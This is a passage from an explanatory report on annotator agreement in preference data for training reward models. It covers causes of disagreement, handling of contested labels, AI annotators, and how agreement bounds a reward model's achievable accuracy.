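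Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one was human-written and the other came from an earlier model. When they discussed the comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time, but their judgments were no longer independent. Comparisons within one policy were the hardest, and they are also the closest to a reward model's task during training, when it ranks several answers from one policy.

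Some studies compare each annotator with the average of the others. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated chatbot answers, and the alpha between each worker and the mean of the others was 0.320. A mean rating is less noisy than one person's rating, so two individual workers would probably have agreed even less.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined the answers to find out why annotators disagreed. They called a comparison "diverging" if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. They built a list of ten causes from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset, and three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 more from each. The proportions below add up to about 160% because one comparison can have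 several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes the server, the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is a gold or silver necklace the better gift? 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot: a numbered list against sections with headings | 20% | 32% |
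| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different poems | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with more or less quantum mechanics | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Physical discipline for pets: one answer rejects the idea, the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of ability | A garbled sum: one answer says it cannot be worked out, the other tries | 4% | 4% |
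| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government: one answer helps, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A loaded question about Latinos: one answer adds context, the other apologises and rejects the premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | Finding a generator of a mathematical group: one answer relies on a method for finding prime numbers | 14% | 24% |

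Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Disputes over safety and refusals are common only in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The proportions are rough, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for the larger ones, and the researchers agreed on the causes with a kappa of just under 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not mistakes by annotators, but their evidence shows only that differing preferences could explain most of it. The "errors" in the table are faults in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. No category covers an annotator who was tired or clicked the wrong button. Most pairs differ in length or format, so many careless labels would look like differences in taste.

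Some disagreements remain even with detailed instructions. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, a woman writes that shopping for a wedding dress makes her anxious because her mother left when she was 14. One summary covers more of her worries but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The instructions ranked the summary's "essence" above its accuracy but gave no strict rules for trading one quality off against another.

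Asking narrower questions can spare annotators some of these trade-offs. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on a single overall preference. Helpfulness and safety can still conflict, but the developers decide how to balance them instead of leaving that to each annotator.

### How reward models score contested comparisons

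If annotators split evenly between two answers, a reward model that represented them well would give both answers nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, using 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, the scores of the two answers differed by 1.57 on average when annotators agreed and by 1.22 when they diverged. The gap was 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. That is closer to the gap when annotators agreed than to the 0.86 gap when most of them considered the answers tied.

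They also tested whether a small gap could identify strongly contested comparisons. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random contested comparison has a smaller gap than a random agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. All the ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored lowest, and its gaps tended to be larger on contested comparisons than on agreed ones.

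Training on only the majority label discards information about disagreement that could keep the reward model from becoming overconfident. Suppose three of four annotators prefer answer A. If the reward model trains on all four labels, the average Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when it predicts a 75% chance that A is preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the difference grows to 4, the average loss rises from 0.56 to 1.02. With only the majority label, the same change lowers the loss from 0.29 to 0.02. A three-to-one split therefore produces the same training signal as a unanimous vote, and the reward model may later push the policy strongly toward the majority's taste in length or format.

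In the experiments, though, keeping all the labels made the Bradley–Terry model less confident generally, without making it better at recognising disputes. On MultiPref, its average probability for the preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed comparisons, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. Zhang and colleagues did better with models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, so that an answer can have a high average and a wide spread. The best of these reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is an improvement but still far too low to identify individual contested comparisons reliably. The MultiPref model matched the ordinary model's accuracy, at about 66%, while the HelpSteer2 model was about two points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

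### Should developers discard contested comparisons?

Many teams discard comparisons when the true preference is unclear. Wang and colleagues removed about 30% of the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference because they could not estimate the true preference confidently and feared adding noise. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested the assumption behind this practice on the summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues.

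They used only comparisons labeled by more than one annotator and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, one with the highest agreement available, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. Because all four sets were the same size, differences in the results reflect which comparisons the model saw rather than how many.

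The mixed set gave the highest accuracy and the low-agreement set clearly the lowest. Gooding and Mansoor also correlated the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, a kind of text that the models had not trained on:

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
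| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement model did well on factual consistency, and the mixed model did well on coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. But the model trained on the random sample had the best average, 0.63 against 0.57 for each of those models, so the table doesn't show that a carefully mixed set beats a random one.

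They then trained a small summarisation policy against each reward model and measured ROUGE, the overlap in wording between a generated summary and a human-written one. The mixed set gave the best scores before overfitting began, and the low-agreement set gave the worst. The high-agreement reward model had good accuracy, but training against it did not improve scores on two of the three versions of ROUGE. ROUGE is a crude measure of quality, and this is one experiment on one task. Gooding and Mansoor also acknowledge that the random and mixed sets were similar because relatively few comparisons had repeated labels.

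Their explanation is that unanimous comparisons often pair a good summary with an obviously bad one, so the reward model learns little from them about close choices. But when annotators split evenly, as they did 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries about a road trip, any single label contradicts half of them.

Discarding comparisons also shrinks the dataset, an effect that this experiment deliberately excluded. Stiennon and colleagues saw this effect when they removed labels that annotators had given with low confidence. The reward model's accuracy fell, even though those labels were individually less useful than confident ones. Removing the workers who agreed least with others did not help either.

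A few labels also don't reliably show which comparisons are evenly split. If 80% of all potential annotators prefer answer A, three randomly chosen annotators will still disagree 48% of the time, so keeping only unanimous comparisons would discard nearly half of the cases with this clear a majority. The evidence justifies dropping or down-weighting comparisons that remain close to even after many labels, but not dropping every two-to-one split.

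Before deciding how to handle disagreement, a team should find out what caused it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend resolving disagreement when the question has one observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, and preserving it when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs. Preference data contain both kinds. If two annotators disagree because one missed a false claim, a fact-check can settle the label. If they disagree over whether a 356-word response is better than a 53-word one, more opinions only show which taste is more common. The individual labels are worth storing in both cases. Zhang and colleagues could study contested comparisons in these datasets only because the creators released the individual annotations, which the public versions had merged into one label.

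### Ratings or pairwise choice?

Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because annotators use rating scales differently. Ziegler and colleagues abandoned an early version that used ratings from 1 to 10 because two good annotators could rank texts similarly but give them quite different numbers, which made it hard to judge an annotator's work.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether comparisons produce more agreement than ratings. Their students rated the answers in 720 pairs from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two answers in each pair. Each pair was assigned to two students, who labelled it in both formats. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, students agreed on 54% of pairs, compared with 59% for direct choices. If a tie counts as compatible with a preference for either answer, ratings produce more agreement than choices, at 86% and 81%.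 Weighted kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for choices. The unfiltered kappas in HelpSteer2 are similarly close, at 0.465 for helpfulness ratings and 0.489 for direct choices.

However, the two formats often produced different labels. A student's converted ratings matched that student's own direct choice on only 60% of pairs, about as often as two different students agreed on direct choices. The most disputed pairs in each format also overlapped by only about 25%. Some of this is probably chance, because disagreement between two people is a noisy measure of how contentious a pair is, and the students did not repeat either format. Still, a team that drops "ambiguous" comparisons may be dropping some that are ambiguous only in the format it used.

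*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for comparisons over ratings. In the study, 15 experts rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made about 24 comparisons involving each painting for each quality judged, and the researchers combined these into a ranking before measuring agreement. They report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. But a typical preference dataset compares each answer only once or a few times, so this result is only weak evidence of how often two annotators will agree on one pair of chatbot answers.

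Comparisons capture differences that ratings miss. Wang and colleagues report that when two answers in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In their early experiments, Bradley–Terry reward models also performed worse when trained on preferences derived from ratings than when trained on direct choices. A team that plans to train on direct choices therefore needs to measure agreement on those choices, even if its annotators agree well when rating the same answers.

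## Does agreement show that the labels are right?

Suppose both annotators in the invented audit skim the answers and always pick the longer one. They agree on all 1,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on their labels learns to prefer longer answers. The labels are perfectly reliable, meaning that a second measurement gives the same result. But they aren't valid, because they don't measure what the team wanted to know, namely which answer is better.

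Low agreement does limit how accurate the labels can be. If every comparison has one right label, exactly one of the audit's two annotators is right on each of the 270 comparisons where they differ. On the other 730, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%, and only evidence other than their agreement can narrow that range.

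Real ratings show the same gap between reliability and validity. SummEval contains 1,700 machine-written summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha within and between the two groups. Among crowdworkers, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 for every quality they rated. Among experts, it ranged from 0.398 for relevance to 0.798 for factual consistency, so the crowdworkers agreed with each other about relevance more than the experts did. Between the groups, alpha never exceeded 0.247. If both groups had applied the same standard with different amounts of noise, alpha between them should have been close to alpha within them. They were probably rating different things, and agreement alone cannot show which group was closer to what the researchers meant by "relevance".

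### Are the labels preferences at all?

Annotators may also have no preference to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question asked months apart, apparently because they had no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same thing happens in preference data, and they sort annotators' responses into four types.

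They looked for these types in PRISM, the dataset with the South African president example, where people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one annotator's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and classified each case by reading it.

| Type | What lies behind the response | Example | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no preference, but the task demands an answer | "Hello", answered with an ordinary greeting | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
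| Constructed preference | a judgment made on the spot from whatever comes to mind | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | confusion or inattention | an answer that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | a real view, perhaps not yet settled | an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

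The last column doesn't show how common each type is in preference data. The researchers selected cases with large gaps, so firm preferences were very unlikely to appear. They also classified cases partly by topic. For example, they called a big swing on a greeting a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain it. They matched the prompt, the answer and the model but apparently not the rest of the conversation, so an annotator may sometimes have had a reason to score the same words differently.

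The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear too. In the main results, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) have gaps of at least 15 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 do (54.9%). The typical annotator's rate, 56.4%, is closer to the second figure.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, swapping the order of the answers, and having annotators label an equivalent item with different wording. They think a label that changes on the repeat suggests a non-attitude, one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference, and one that changes with the order suggests that the annotator is not reading carefully.

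All three test whether one person judges consistently, so someone who always picks the longer answer passes them all. Two annotators can also pass while each holding a settled but different idea of "helpful", one looking for information and the other for emotional support. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups.

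### Similar prompts are not identical prompts

The position paper's second dataset is PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings. This gave them seven pairs of prompts and 673 cases in which one person rated both prompts in a pair. In 35.7% of those cases, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which the researchers counted as inconsistent.

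In the paper's own analysis, though, the two prompts make the same request in only three of the seven pairs. In the other four, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a careful annotator should score them differently. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and in those an annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rephrased version. It's hard to see what values would explain that, but the evidence comes from three pairs, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

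The paper's most alarming result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This uses another definition of inconsistency. Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, the researchers calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings

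They split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew panels of five. They then took each panel's majority vote, using 50 as the cut-off for "harmful".

This measure doesn't use repeated prompts, and prompts within one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. Suppose one annotator gives every self-harm prompt a 95, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about keeping a friend safe. The first gets a ratio of zero and the second a much higher one, though the second has probably read the prompts more carefully. Such uniformly high scoring could also explain why annotators with low ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The ratio varied much more between themes than between annotators (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008), as one would expect if it depended mainly on the prompts in each theme.

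The 18.6% is good evidence that a small panel's verdicts depend on who is on it, but poor evidence that the removed annotators were unstable or that the remaining ones gave better labels. Some close verdicts would flip with any smaller pool. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their appendix that 17 prompts flipped when only the low-ratio annotators remained and 11 flipped when only the high-ratio annotators did, but they give no total for either count. Randomly chosen halves of the annotator pool would show how many flips to expect without selecting for consistency. The paper also leaves open whether filtering annotators this way makes a better reward model.

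### Can an unstable choice still carry a preference?

People who change their answers may still lean one way. Suppose an annotator has a favourite on every comparison and picks it 75% of the time. The chance of giving the same label twice is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Another annotator has firm opinions on a quarter of the comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance of a repeated label is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, again 62.5%. A repeat test can't distinguish these two annotators, even though the first one's labels carry a little information about every comparison and the second one's are random on three quarters of them.

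Ghafouri and colleagues accept the first reading for many constructed preferences and agree that training on a 75% preference can be defensible. They object to doing so when the annotator has no preference, or when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording.

Irrelevant influences on annotators, such as wording or length, harm a reward model more than annotators having no preference. Labels from annotators with no preference are close to random and partly cancel out over many comparisons. Irrelevant influences push the scores in a consistent direction, so more data of the same kind reinforces the error.

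Ratings may also make people look less stable than comparisons would. An annotator in a bad mood who scores both answers 20 points lower still ranks them in the same order. Both of the paper's datasets are ratings, so its inconsistency rates don't apply directly to comparisons.

### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators can also disagree because both answers are good. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya and "1963" for the larger country that included Sabah and Sarawak. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that keeping only the most popular answer discards others that people also accept.

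The final sample of 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local questions of language, religion, work and similar subjects. Each prompt had three answers, each from a different AI model. For each prompt, three participants marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all of the answers or none. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants.

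However, participants were lenient and marked "acceptable" in 625 of their 963 judgments, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted any given answer about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers accepted by a majority. The observed 79% is therefore no evidence that participants agreed on particular answers. By a stricter measure, 21.5% of prompts had at least two unanimously accepted answers, compared with about 18% expected from random acceptance. With 107 prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

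The participants' reasons are better evidence. One prompt concerned the use of Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three participants accepted an answer with practical advice for corporate life. Two also accepted a sensible answer that explained the tension between national identity and the language habits of private firms.

A reward model scores every answer and can give two good ones nearly the same score. But comparisons don't establish whether two answers with close scores are both good or both bad, because the training loss depends only on the difference between scores. A team that needs to know this can do what Chua and colleagues did and ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better.

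### AI annotators

How well an AI annotator matches people depends on which people and which comparisons. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) first asked trained in-house annotators and annotators from the general public to label the same 209 comparisons, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same label on 70% of the comparisons and opposite labels on 4.5%.

GPT-4, then a leading model, labelled a separate selection of 85 comparisons, most of which the two groups had disagreed on. It matched the trained annotators on 64% and the outside annotators on 44%. The 64% can't fairly be compared with the 70%, because the 85 cases were harder, but the paper's main text makes that comparison to suggest that AI annotators are less consistent with experts than people are. Where the two groups differed, GPT-4 could match at most one of them, so its two figures could not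 both be high. The result does suggest that GPT-4 agreed with the trained annotators more often than with the outside annotators, at least on disputed cases.

An AI annotator may not agree with itself either. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each, with identical prompts and settings, on 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chatbot conversations. They also compared the verdicts with human ones:

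| Annotator | Alpha with itself over three runs | Alpha with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.507 | 0.385 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.563 | 0.426 |
| Another person | not measured | 0.478 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be more consistent. The last row has no figure, and nobody knows how often the human annotators would have repeated their own verdicts.

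A developer can remove the inconsistency by turning off the randomness that AI models normally use to choose each word. Every run then gives the same result. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this on SummaC, a test of whether summaries are faithful to their source articles, self-agreement became perfect but the labels got no better. Qwen 3's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 79.2% without randomness and averaged 79.4% with it. For all three models, the drop was no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning randomness off hurts performance.

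A majority vote over three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy slightly, to 80.6%. Most of its errors remained, so they were either mistakes the model makes repeatedly or faults in the human labels.

The same problem arises with several AI annotators. Suppose two models each label 80% of comparisons correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of comparisons, and a label they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every comparison, but the shared label is right only 80% of the time, so the higher agreement comes with less reliable labels. Shared errors are plausible because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, earlier work has found that AI annotators can favour long answers and answers in a particular position. If all the models in a panel have the same bias, the panel's majority vote will have it too.

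Models can also interpret the same question differently. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six AI judges to classify user questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, Llama 3.3 called 80.9% of them safe, while Gemma 3 called only 12.7% safe. Gemma put most of them in a middle category for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. That is a defensible reading of the instructions, but rerunning either model would not have revealed the difference in interpretation.

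### Can an AI annotator take a person's place?

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, propose a way to test whether a model can replace a human annotator without changing agreement much. They calculate alpha for a group of human annotators, replace one person's labels with the model's, and calculate it again. They do this for each person in turn and repeat the procedure on many random samples of the items. They then use an equivalence test to check whether they can rule out a change in alpha larger than a set margin.

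The model passed the equivalence test on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, which concerns the truth of public statements (p = 0.155). Failing the test doesn't prove that the model and the people differ.

Passing shows that the model fits the group's level of agreement, which is still a measure of reliability rather than accuracy. If people barely agree, someone who answered at random could replace one of them without changing alpha much. An AI annotator that was right more often than the people could fail because it would change the group's alpha. This matters little for film ratings, where the goal is close to matching people's tastes, but a fact-checking team would want the more accurate annotator.

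A more direct version of the test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both that annotator's labels and the model's labels with the other annotators' labels. If the model matches the others at least as often as the left-out annotator does, it is a reasonable substitute for one more annotator from that group, but it will still share any error that the whole group makes.

### Checks against outside facts

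Some questions have a correct answer that doesn't depend on annotators' judgment, such as who South Africa's president is, whether a program passes its tests, or what a sum equals. A team can collect comparisons in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and count how often annotators chose the correct one. It should report separately the cases where the wrong answer is longer or more polished, since careless annotators do worst on those. This check covers only correctness, and a correct answer can still be rude or useless.

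When there are too few natural cases, the team can plant comparisons with known labels among the ordinary ones. Many teams plant easy items to catch people who aren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest using clear cases to measure how much an attentive person's scores normally vary, so that a team can decide how large a change counts as inconsistent. Easy items don't test much else, and the paper reports that some inconsistencies remained among annotators who had passed attention checks.

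Planted items are more informative when they target a suspected error. The team can test for a bias toward length by pairing a short correct answer with a longer one that contains a false claim. The two skimming annotators from the start of this section would get every such item wrong, even though they always agree. AI annotators should label the same items, because they may have the same bias.

Questions without a known answer need expert adjudication, in which a specialist who has not seen the labels checks the claims and decides. Agreed comparisons need this check as well as the disputed ones that teams naturally send to the expert. Suppose the audit's team sends 100 of the 730 agreed comparisons and 100 of the 270 disputed ones. The expert rejects the shared label on 12 of the agreed ones and sides with the first annotator on 55 of the disputed ones. At these rates, about 88 of the 730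 agreed labels are wrong, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 145, and adjudicating only the disputes would have left all of those errors in the data. The first annotator is right on about 79% of all comparisons.

Experts need checking too. In SummEval's first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowdworkers did, with a kappa of 0.413 compared with 0.492. The experts' kappa rose to 0.713 only in a second round. At least two experts should therefore judge some of the same comparisons independently before anyone treats their verdicts as the standard.

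No expert can supply the right label for a matter of taste, such as the choice between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. The team can still test whether the labels predict anything outside the labeling task. Ghafouri and colleagues treat predicting people's actual choices as one sign of a genuine preference. If annotators prefer long answers but users who can choose a response length keep switching to short ones, the labels are a poor guide to what users want, even if the annotators agree with each other.

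## How accurate can a reward model be when annotators disagree?

A good predictor can match annotators more often than they match each other. In the invented audit, the reward model matches the first annotator on 75% of comparisons, and the second annotator matches the first on 73%. Many researchers would conclude that the reward model has reached its limit, because they mistakenly treat agreement between people as the highest accuracy a model can achieve. For example, *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.724 between experts, calls it "the appropriate ceiling" for an AI judge, and concludes that GPT-5.5 reaches 82% of it.

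### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Two annotators chosen at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A predictor that always picks A matches a random annotator 80% of the time. It does better than a second annotator because it never picks the minority answer.

In general, if a share p of annotators prefers A, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best predictor matches one label with probability max(p, 1 − p). Call this larger share m. Since 1 − m is never larger than m:

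m² + (1 − m)² ≤ m² + m(1 − m) = m

So agreement on a comparison is never higher than the best predictor's accuracy on it. If agreement on that comparison is a, solving a = m² + (1 − m)² for m gives (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. The square root flattens as a rises, so when agreement varies between comparisons, the average of m is lower than this formula gives for the average agreement. For independent annotators from one population with average agreement a, therefore:

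a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With the audit's 73% agreement between annotators, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 73% and 83.9%. The lower end applies if annotators are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%. A perfect predictor would then match an annotator's label on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 73% overall, the same as a second annotator. The upper end applies if every comparison is equally contested, with 83.9% of annotators on one side. The audit's reward model could therefore have anywhere from zero to almost nine points left to gain. Sampling error adds uncertainty, since the 70% to 76% interval for agreement puts the upper end between 81.6% and 86.1%.

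With balanced labels, kappa equals 2a − 1, so the best predictor's kappa can be as high as the square root of the annotators' kappa. For the experts with a kappa of 0.724, that limit is 0.85. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.591 would be about 69% of the limit, compared with 82% of the experts' kappa. The true limit may be higher because the study compared the judge with majority votes rather than single experts.

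### Tests of the belief

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the belief by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one number per item. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the annotators at an average kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. For balanced labels, these kappas equal 67.5% and 58% raw agreement. The formula above gives a ceiling between 58% and 70% here, so the model was close to the top of that range.

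They then gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how random their choices were, and hid from the model a variable that the annotators used. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 47 of 54 combinations. Its advantage grew when the annotators' thresholds differed, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. All seven failures involved the hidden variable, two when it influenced the annotators weakly and five when it influenced them more strongly. In six of the seven, the model's predictions were also partly random. A reward model that misses something annotators care about can likewise fall short of their agreement, whatever the ceiling on its accuracy is.

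Richie and colleagues also found that agreement and model performance had a correlation of 0.48 across simulations, which may explain why the belief in an agreement ceiling has lasted. That belief has practical drawbacks. They describe a team that built a new word-similarity benchmark partly because models had reached the "agreement ceiling" on the old ones, even though the old ones could still have been used to distinguish better models from worse ones.

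*AltRA-Test* (2026) supports the same conclusion with real annotators. It replaced one human annotation with an AI judge's and recalculated the panel's agreement, which stayed the same or rose in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The evidence is weaker for preference data, because human agreement was below 0.2 on most of the preference datasets, and almost any substitute can match agreement that low.

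### Correcting accuracy for label error

If every comparison in the audit is equally contested, 16.1% of the test labels go against the majority preference, meaning the answer that most of the annotator population would choose. When the reward model picks the majority's favourite on one of these comparisons, the test counts it as an error. Let x be the share of comparisons on which the reward model picks the majority's favourite. Then:

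0.75 = 0.839x + 0.161(1 − x)

x = (0.75 − 0.161) / (0.839 − 0.161) ≈ 0.87

So an accuracy of 75% against one annotator would mean about 87% against the majority preference. This correction would make no sense if half the comparisons were evenly split, because those comparisons have no majority preference.

The correction also assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. This is reasonable if the target is the majority preference and a new, randomly chosen annotator supplies each test label, but not if the target is which answer is actually better. Suppose 161 of the 1,000 labels are wrong because the annotators favored longer answers, and the reward model has learned the same bias. It could match all 161 wrong labels and 589 of the right ones. Its measured accuracy would still be 75%, and the formula would still give 87%, but it would pick the better answer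 only 58.9% of the time. If it instead matched none of the wrong labels and 750 of the right ones, its measured accuracy would also be 75%, but it would pick the better answer 91.1% of the time.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. In the audit, accuracy against the combined labels is 75%. The bound holds when errors are unrelated, since accuracy against the truth is then 87%, but it fails when errors are shared and accuracy against the truth is 58.9%.

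The correction also raises a reward model's accuracy more when the labels are worse. In the previous section's example, an expert's checks implied that the first annotator was right on about 79% of comparisons. Assuming a label accuracy of 79% instead of 83.9% raises the corrected accuracy from 87% to 93%, although the reward model is the same. A corrected figure should therefore appear beside the measured one, with the assumed label accuracy.

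If the first annotator also labelled much of the training data, the reward model can learn that person's habits and score above the formula's ceiling of 83.9% on their test labels. The ceiling applies to labels from the population, not to predictions about one annotator whose labels the model trained on.

### Labels from a majority vote

A team can also reduce label error directly by collecting more labels for each comparison. If each of three annotators has probability m of picking the majority's favourite, their vote picks it with probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m). When m is 0.839, that probability is about 93%.

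| Raw agreement between two annotators | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest ceiling, one label | Highest ceiling, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% | 81.3% |
| 65% | 65% | 77.4% | 87.0% |
| 73% | 73% | 83.9% | 93.1% |
| 77% | 77% | 86.7% | 95.2% |

The lowest ceiling is the same for single labels and three-person majority labels, because when annotators are evenly split on a comparison, the majority vote is as random as a single label. If all comparisons were equally contested, the audit's reward model would score about 82% against majority labels and 75% against single labels. Accuracies are therefore not comparable between test sets with different numbers of labels per comparison.

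Collecting more ratings per item can help a lot when single judgments are very noisy. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that a model's correlation with people's ratings of how safe a street looks can reach at most 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. To get this benefit when evaluating a reward model, a team can add labels only to the test set, which is usually much smaller than the training set.

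### Where in the range is a dataset?

Average agreement can't show whether a dataset is near the upper or the lower end of the range, and a third label per comparison doesn't help. At 73% agreement, three annotators will be unanimous on 59.5% of comparisons, whether all comparisons are equally contested or the data mix unanimous and evenly split ones. A fourth label does distinguish the two cases, because about 11% of comparisons will split two against two in the first case and about 20% in the second.

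*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs, has enough labels to try this. Its vote counts imply that two designers agree 57.6% of the time, so the ceiling for a single label is between 57.6% and 69.5%. The two extremes predict different splits:

| | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted if all comparisons are equally contested | 16.5% | 38.6% | 44.9% |
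| Predicted if comparisons are either unanimous or evenly split | 20.5% | 26.5% | 53.0% |
| Observed | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |

The observed votes are much closer to the first row, so the ceiling is probably near the top of its range. Other mixtures of easy and hard comparisons could produce similar votes, but the second row clearly does not fit these data.

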